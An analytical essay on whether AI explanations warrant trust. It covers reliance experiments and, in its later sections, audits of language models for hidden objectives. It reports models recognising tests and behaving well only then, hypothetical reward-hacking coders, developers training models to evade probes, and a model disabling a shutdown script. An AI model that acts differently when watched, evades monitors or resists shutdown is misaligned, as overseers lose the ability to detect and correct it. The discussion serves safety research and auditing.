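In a 2004 paper on automation, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, such as approving a loan because the model recommended it. A loan officer may distrust a model and still follow it because there are forty files left to clear. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, describe Lee and See's account as a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and warn that what people say about their trust does not reliably predict what they do.

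Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) ties it to a "contract", a specific thing people expect of the system, such as predicting defaults accurately or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy for a given contract if it can meet it. People can trust a model that is not trustworthy and distrust one that is. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust.

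Jacovi and Miller call trust "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse (or better), and measuring their trust again. If an officer trusts the model because its interface looks professional, making the model worse will not change that trust, so the trust is unwarranted. Unwarranted trust may still do no harm, since a developer with a large budget can afford both a professional interface and a good model. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

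An explanation, like a professional-looking screen, can make people trust a system whether or not the system deserves it. If people trust a system just because it gives reasons, they will go on trusting it when the reasons are bad.

### A hundred loan applications

Suppose a model recommends approval or refusal for 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. Three officers review its recommendations. Amira accepts all of them. Ben rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, but also 5 of the right ones. Carla accepts 80, as Ben does, but chooses them at random. Because there are only two possible decisions, rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision.

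| Officer | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 75 | 5 | 80 | 90 |
| Carla | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

Ben relies on the model less than Amira and makes ten more right decisions. Carla relies on it exactly as often as Ben but makes 22 fewer. How often people rely on a model therefore doesn't show whether their reliance is appropriate. Researchers look separately at overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice).

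Now suppose the bank adds persuasive explanations. Ben starts accepting 4 of the 5 right recommendations that he used to reject, but also 12 of the 15 wrong ones. He accepts 96 recommendations in total but makes only 82 right decisions. A staff survey would probably find that he trusts the model more than before.

In general, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that someone accepts, and *b* the share of wrong ones that they accept. Their share of right decisions is

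*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

If an explanation raises *a* and *b* by the same amount *t*, the share of right decisions changes by *t*(2*p* − 1). When the model is right 80% of the time, an explanation that adds ten percentage points to both produces six more right decisions per hundred, even though it hasn't helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. When the model is right half the time, the same explanation changes nothing. So in an experiment with an accurate model, an explanation can look useful when it has only made people more likely to follow the model.

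*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which people did better with help from a model that came with explanations. In all eight, the model would have done better still on its own. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone scored 87.0%.

### Explanations that language models write

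When a chatbot explains an answer, it usually gives reasons why the answer is correct rather than describing how the model reached it. Most people who read AI explanations today probably read this kind.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. They had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. They then showed the participants replies from an invented chatbot called Theta. The participants did not know that half of the replies were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

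Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used questions that participants were unlikely to be able to check. High-school graduates judged whether a model had correctly answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of the five groups had about 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

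| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| With full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| With summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
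| With argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers measures how well people told them apart. At baseline, it was negative for Theta, probably because the wrong answers matched what many participants already believed. Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong, but acceptance rose more for right ones, so people did slightly better overall. Explanations also made people more confident when Theta was wrong (5.47 out of 7, up from 4.92) and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources alone helped more, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

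Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Reading the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call false trust, was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the others). People who read the two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the improvement over no explanation amounts to around seven judgements and could easily be chance.

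Participants judged the model's answers less accurately when they said that the full reasoning had helped them see how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they said the reasoning had not helped.

Park and colleagues tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 participants saw a picture of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those that skipped an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that had no error. Participants who agreed more with the verdict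 tended to trust the system more (the correlation was 0.82). Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors but had no clear effect on their trust in the system.

These detection rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the study asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error. The low rate for missing steps is the most worrying result, because omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in real models' reasoning. In the experiment described earlier, reasoning models used hints without mentioning them, and those omissions would also be hard to spot.

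### Experiments with simpler models

Researchers had found much the same with older systems, which suggests that the fluency of language models is not the only cause of these results. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do well just by following its recommendations. Some participants saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in a review or a short written argument for an answer to a test question.

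On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the model's prediction gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The other two tasks had the same pattern. On beer reviews and law school questions, explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that people could spot most of the model's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to be wary of it.

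Letting people question the system does not seem to make their trust better founded. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a conversational assistant that explained a model's advice. People who trusted the system more were less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to follow wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out.

A defender of interpretability could reply that attributions and chatbot arguments are often unfaithful, and that people would do better with a model they could read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula. The simplest formula started with a constant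 and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while a longer one used eight inputs.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's price. But they did not follow the model more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they said they were more confident in the model's predictions than people who saw an eight-input black box, but they departed from those predictions just as much, so their greater stated trust did not lead them to rely on the model more.

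The unexpected result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added the full $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among people warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

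This result weakens the case for explanations more than the chatbot studies do. The formula was completely faithful, and people understood it well enough to predict its output, so the first three premises of the argument for interpretability held. The fourth failed because people did not use their understanding to catch the mistake. However, the participants were laypeople doing a short online task, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms.

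### Making people think first

If people skim explanations, designers can try to prevent it with cognitive forcing functions, which are interventions that interrupt quick judgement and push people to reason about the case in front of them. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

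*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions, in a study of 199 people. Participants had to find the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate to a meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three delayed conditions, participants either made their own decision first, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button to see the suggestion. Another group had no AI.

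| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation immediately followed the wrong suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the groups that were forced to think. That is a large drop in overreliance, but people with no AI still did far better on these meals. Across all meals, forcing people to think made no significant difference to success. The averages imply that the gain was about cancelled out by a loss on meals where the AI was right, with success falling from roughly 72% to 67%.

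Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each of the two mistakes does. A hospital might accept several needless second opinions to avoid one missed tumour, but a shop that uses AI to sort returns would not accept several needless checks to avoid one wrongly sorted item.

Users may also resist the designs that reduce overreliance the most, which participants rated lowest. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse on the meals where it was wrong. The benefits were also uneven. People who enjoy effortful thinking chose the best replacement more often when the AI was wrong (11%, up from 2%), but for everyone else the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

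### The cost of checking an answer

Buçinca and colleagues attribute overreliance partly to mental shortcuts. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) see it as closer to a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of catching a mistake, and often decide not to check. On this view, explanations usually fail to reduce overreliance because they don't make checking easier. For example, reading a model's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

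The reasoning can be put as an inequality. Let *q* be the chance that the model is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the mistake, *B* the value of catching it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

*q* × *d* × *B* > *c*

Suppose catching a mistake is worth £100, the model is wrong 20% of the time, and a check always finds the mistake. A check is then worth £20 on average, so an officer whose time costs £30 an hour should spend up to 40 minutes on it. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, a check is worth £1, or two minutes of the officer's time. An explanation helps if it lowers *c* or raises *d*. The inequality also implies that people have less reason to check a model as it improves, so they will tend to miss the mistakes that remain.

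Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Mazes suit this because following a proposed route can be much quicker than finding one. When the maze was easy, people relied on the AI's wrong answers as often with explanations as without, as in earlier research. When the maze was harder, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced it further, and so did paying people more for correct answers. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

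This account makes sense of several other results. Some of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Such a contradiction is easy to notice, and Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained one. By contrast, few participants could check the answers to the exam problems, so many had to judge them by how convincing the explanation sounded.

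The effect of sources is harder to explain, because they reduced acceptance of Theta's wrong answers even though participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. Perhaps the participants who clicked checked enough to move the average, or perhaps the links made others more cautious.

The apartment experiments suggest that a model can be easy to understand, as the two-input formula was, without its prices being easy to check. To check the price, people had to notice the layout and ask whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is really worth $350,000. The warning drew their attention to this without telling them anything about the model.

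An explanation cannot make a forecast easy to verify. Anyone can check a route through a maze by following it to the exit, but a loan officer cannot check today whether an applicant will repay over the next five years. An explanation can still prompt the officer to check an input, such as a payslip, or reveal an unlawful reason. Bail decisions and much medical prognosis also depend on forecasts that cannot be checked at the time, so explanations may help least in some of the decisions for which people most want them.

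### What the meta-analyses add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

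The same researchers have since automated their analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, extracts the results and updates the averages. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Few of these studies were in the 2024 analysis, so the basic pattern has persisted with much more capable models.

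The newer analysis is more encouraging about explanations than the individual experiments are. People gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But this gain is measured against people working alone, so an explanation can increase it merely by getting people to accept more answers from a model that is better than they are. In these experiments, the AI generally beat people on decision tasks. The paper reports no similar link between explanations and outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone, which would be better evidence that people had learned when to overrule the AI.

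Vaccaro and colleagues also call the finding exploratory. The experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Dividing the work, so that the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, helped on both measures. That suggests a bank might gain more from having a model check the arithmetic while an officer interviews the applicant than from having the officer review the model's reasons.

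### Measured reliability and the comparison with medicines

If explanations seldom help people spot wrong answers, perhaps trust should rest on a system's record of accuracy. Patients trust many medicines because of evidence that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI the same way and put demonstrated accuracy ahead of explanation.

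Jacovi and Miller treat two routes to trust as legitimate. People can trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for a diagnosis, or one with a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and Miller call the first kind of trust intrinsic, because it comes from seeing that the reasoning is what it should be, and the second extrinsic, because it comes from observed performance. Intrinsic trust is harder for the user, who has to understand the reasoning and already know roughly what good reasoning looks like. A patient without medical training gains little from a short decision tree about chemotherapy, even if it is easy to read.

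Some of the experiments support this view. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, confidence scores alone helped people as much as scores and explanations together. These scores were a form of measured reliability, since the researchers had adjusted them to match how often the model was right. However, Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions.

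The main reply is that past reliability is weak evidence of how a model will perform in new conditions. Jacovi and Miller list three conditions for a test to justify trust: the test cases must represent future cases, the process that generates cases must stay nearly the same, and the score must measure what people care about. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants with regular salaries and 60% of seasonal workers. If one applicant in ten is a seasonal worker, the model is right 91.5% of the time. If the lender expands into a farming region where half of the applicants are seasonal workers, the same model's accuracy drops to 77.5%, which the lender could not have predicted from the 91.5% figure alone.

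Drug trials have this problem too, because a trial in middle-aged adults may not predict how a drug affects people of 85. Regulators therefore approve drugs for particular uses and collect reports of harm afterwards, and a lender could do something similar. But a credit model's record of reliability goes out of date sooner than a drug's. People's bodies change slowly and a tablet's ingredients stay the same, whereas within months a recession can change which borrowers default, and a supplier can replace a model overnight.

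Knowing how something works can help people predict what it will do in untested cases. Once pharmacologists know which liver enzyme breaks down a drug, they can predict that another drug that blocks the enzyme will make the first one build up in the body, even if nobody has tested the two together. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their own model put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, so they knew to test it on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They say that this would have been harder with a black box.

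The understanding that helped them came from examining the whole of a simple model for weaknesses. An officer who reads a separate explanation for each applicant is in a much worse position, and the proofs described earlier show that, for complex models, such explanations often rule out nothing about other cases. The reply from new conditions is therefore a better argument for letting specialists study a model before and during its use than for giving every user explanations of its decisions.

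Some safeguards do not require explaining the model. A lender can measure accuracy separately for groups such as seasonal workers, keep measuring after launch, and warn officers when an application is unlike those in the test data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to give such warnings. Theirs worked well, but they had included the unusual apartments deliberately and knew which ones to flag. In practice, a second model would have to detect unusual cases that nobody had anticipated.

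## The argument that safety audits must look inside the model

An auditor who studies a large language model before its release has more time than a loan officer with forty files to clear. But a capable language model may detect that it is being tested and answer differently, whereas a credit model processes a test application like any other.

Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and the training unintentionally gives it the objective of getting high scores by any means that graders will miss. If the model can recognise tests, it can write honest code in all of them and cheat only in real use. Its test results will then match those of a model that never cheats. The argument for looking inside starts from this possibility:

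1. Auditors want to show that a model has no hidden objective.
2. A model with a hidden objective can behave in tests exactly like a model without one.
3. Good behaviour in tests therefore cannot show that there is no hidden objective.
4. The two models must differ somewhere in their weights, and the difference may be visible in their activations.
5. Auditors therefore need internal evidence, which comes from weights and activations, as well as behavioural evidence, which comes from inputs and outputs.

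Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a model that behaves identically to a safe one in tests may still do harm on other inputs. If the two behaved identically on every possible input, both would be safe whatever their objectives. Even if their weights differ, there is no guarantee that anyone can find the difference or tell what it means.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being in a test. When they subtracted this direction while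 the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour if the direction also carried concepts related to misalignment. DeepMind's researchers doubt that it did, but say this is important to check.

### What auditors get to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access.

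| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input | Test sets, manual attacks, and automated attacks that need only outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Interpretability tools, attacks that use gradients, and further training |
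| White-box | The model itself, including its weights | All of the above, and copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests | Tracing problems to the data or methods, and designing better tests |

When Casper and colleagues wrote, companies had mostly given outside auditors black-box access. These auditors tend to miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger, including backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular input sets off. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so if a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer.

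Companies have good reason to guard their weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. De facto white-box access addresses most of this concern by letting the auditor run the same analyses without taking a copy of the weights.

Deeper access would help even auditors who distrust interpretability. They could train the model further to bring out a harmful capability it does not normally show, or use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that make it fail. Both techniques produce behaviour that others can check. The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 was also behavioural evidence, because the researchers altered the activations and observed what the model did. So the case for giving auditors the weights is stronger than the case for relying on what interpretability tools find in them.

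### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that external evaluators still work mainly with behavioural evidence. It examines 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and describes an "audit gap" between the access these documents presume and the access independent auditors have. It calls a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

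Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural testing is enough to show that a model has a capability, or to set limits on its bias and on how it handles specified inputs. They think it cannot show that a model has no hidden objective or never deceives. For example, a single success proves that a model can break into a computer, but a failure may mean only that the model held back. They accept behavioural evidence for "narrow capability bounds" but not for "bounded catastrophic capability", perhaps because a model is more likely to hide a dangerous capability than a harmless one.

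Seth and Sankarapu's ratings conflate a lack of access with a lack of good methods. They define the gap as the difference between the access needed to collect the evidence an instrument accepts and the access auditors have. But they find a gap in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which by their own coding accepts behavioural evidence that auditors can already collect. The rating seems to reflect a judgment that this evidence is too weak for the claim. Giving auditors the weights would not fix that unless they also had a method that could find hidden objectives, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself.

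An obvious objection is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on the basis of tests and documented safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, though Seth and Sankarapu do not make this point.

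### What a clean result is worth

The value of a test depends on how often it raises an alarm for each kind of model. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a model has a hidden objective. Let *c* be the catch rate, the chance of an alarm if it has one, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance of an alarm if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden objective after a clean result is

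*p*(1 − *c*) / [ *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) ]

and after an alarm it is

*pc* / [ *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f* ]

Suppose auditors start with a probability of 5%. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would have a hidden objective and 9,500 would not.

| Test | True alarms | False alarms | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test that both kinds of model always pass | 0 | 0 | No alarms occur | 5% |
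| Probe that catches 95%, with 1% false alarms | 475 | 95 | 83% | 0.3% |
| Probe that catches 30%, with 1% false alarms | 150 | 95 | 61% | 3.6% |

The behavioural test doesn't change the auditors' estimate of the probability that a model has a hidden objective. The better probe misses only 25 of the 500 models that have one, so a clean result is reassuring. The weaker probe misses 350, so a clean result barely changes the probability, but an alarm is still informative because few models without a hidden objective set off the probe. When a probe raises an alarm, its false-alarm rate matters more than its miss rate. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 1%, a model flagged by the better probe would have only a 33% probability of having a hidden objective.

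The first row assumes that behavioural tests never expose a model's hidden objective. If each test had a 20% chance of exposing one, ten independent tests would expose 89% of them, and passing all ten would lower the probability of a hidden objective to about 0.6%, nearly as good a result as the better probe gives. Real tests are not independent, though, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise others like it. The argument for internal evidence is therefore stronger the more reliably a model recognises tests.

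### Why nobody knows the catch rate

The figures for the better probe come from a 2025 experiment by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Seth and Sankarapu cite. The probes caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Those rates are for single responses, but an auditor has to judge a whole model. If an honest model gives 100 responses and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. A model may also have a hidden objective without lying in any response the auditor examines.

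To measure how often a method finds hidden objectives, researchers need models known to have them, so they usually train a model to have one. A planted objective may leave clearer traces than one that arose by accident. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more subtly.

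Using a probe in real audits does not reveal its catch rate either, because an auditor whose probe flags nothing cannot tell whether the model was free of deception or the probe missed it. The rate can also change. A new model may represent deception differently from the one researchers tested the probe on, and a developer who knows which probe the auditor will use could train a model to pass it.

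Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that internal evidence could prove as fragile as behavioural evidence. They propose a trial in which an auditor must reproduce three results: a probe's accuracy, the effect of disabling the parts of the model that supposedly produce a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Agreement among the three would be stronger evidence than any one alone. But their main example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, which auditors can also test by asking the model for such help, so success there would not show that the methods find hidden objectives.

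### Amodei's case for urgency

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for faster progress in interpretability in his well-known April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that developers cannot rule out deception by consulting a model's design, because they set the conditions for training but do not design the mechanisms that result. Behaviour is also unreliable evidence, since a deceptive model could act as if it were honest. Amodei compares interacting with a model to find out whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The same opacity makes it hard to prove that the danger is real, leaving only theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

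Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He hoped to achieve this through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts and steps people can follow. Anthropic's researchers had traced how a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. They had also found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so this was perhaps 3% of the total.

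Amodei bet that the scan would exist within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, but also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would arrive three to nine years after the AI. The essay calls for more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. The controls might give democracies a one- or two-year lead, and they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

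A two-year delay would not close even the smallest of these gaps. Amodei replies that partial progress still helps, because each advance makes some problems easier to find. Anthropic also has a nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This makes the plan more realistic, but a tool that finds most problems is much less useful for showing that a model has none.

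### Nanda's case for one layer among several

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped found mechanistic interpretability, replied soon afterwards in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws but objects that people hold them to a stricter standard than they hold interpretability. He had once believed that only interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards.

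Nanda mostly doubts that researchers can prove a model is not deceptive. Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no correct answers to check them against. If they find no sign of deception, they may have overlooked it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, a standard well above that of a probe that misses one case in twenty. Without a breakthrough, Nanda expects neither approach to meet this standard for AI far more capable than people.

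Nanda still wants auditors and developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 40% of dangerous actions, and a probe misses 70%. If their misses are independent, only 28% of dangerous actions get past both. If the probe catches only what the monitor also catches, 40% still get past. A poor probe can therefore be worth having if it fails in different cases from the monitor. Probes also take little enough compute to run all the time, so developers can save slower checks for the cases that a probe flags. Researchers can also use interpretability to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then test them in other ways.

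One reader responded that internal evidence is sometimes necessary, not just an extra layer, because behavioural results cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that produces the same results. This is correct, but it does not answer Nanda, because internal evidence can be necessary to show that a model has no hidden objective and still be too weak to show it.

Another reader pointed out that companies train commercial chatbots heavily to sound friendly, so asking a model about its goals may work better in research than on a real product. Someone who works on AI control, which tries to limit the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned, said this was why researchers in that field usually assume such methods will fail. Nanda agreed in principle but thought some behavioural methods could still work despite this training.

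A more ambitious reply was that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. A critic answered that existing explanations cover no more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda doubted that researchers could reach 99.9%, and added that many parts that each make sense might still combine in unexpected ways.

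The commenter on AI control also doubted that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without showing them its behaviour. This is a serious problem for an auditor, who may have to persuade a regulator to block a product that has passed every test. Even with the better probe in the example above, one alarm in six would be false, and the developer would point this out to the regulator.

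### Whether reverse engineering is the wrong aim

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might take up less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

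Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has a poor record, and describe its returns as "roughly nonexistent". A pattern that seemed to explain one neuron in BERT, an early language model, vanished when researchers tried different text. DeepMind's researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

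A model's size is a convincing argument against trying to explain all of it, but an auditor can ask a narrower question. Anthropic's researchers could alter Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested by using a single direction in its activations, although they understood little of the rest of the model. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a hidden objective may affect behaviour only in rare circumstances.

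The Sonnet 4.5 work came after the article and makes "roughly nonexistent" look too strong for research on model internals in general. But it supports representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which looks for patterns across many neurons that represent a concept such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Subtracting a direction from the activations is one such method. DeepMind's team notes that sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

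Representation engineering still leaves the catch rate unknown. When a reader asked whether it could make interpretability highly reliable, Nanda replied that the pessimistic forecast already allowed for it. Nanda "would be shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar material in new generations of models.

### The turn to practical problems

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes", simple tools that are "really boring" but work. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in favour of "pragmatic" interpretability. Its researchers now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest methods first, whether or not these look inside the model.

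One reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders, on which they had spent much of 2024. They had judged progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the activations, but this was a poor guide to whether the features were useful. They had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part they didn't. They still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

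Some researchers no longer believe that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Behavioural evidence was enough here because the model wrote down its reasons and the researchers could test them. A model that hid its reasons would have been harder to investigate this way.

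Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will discourage fundamental discoveries. One commenter observed that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

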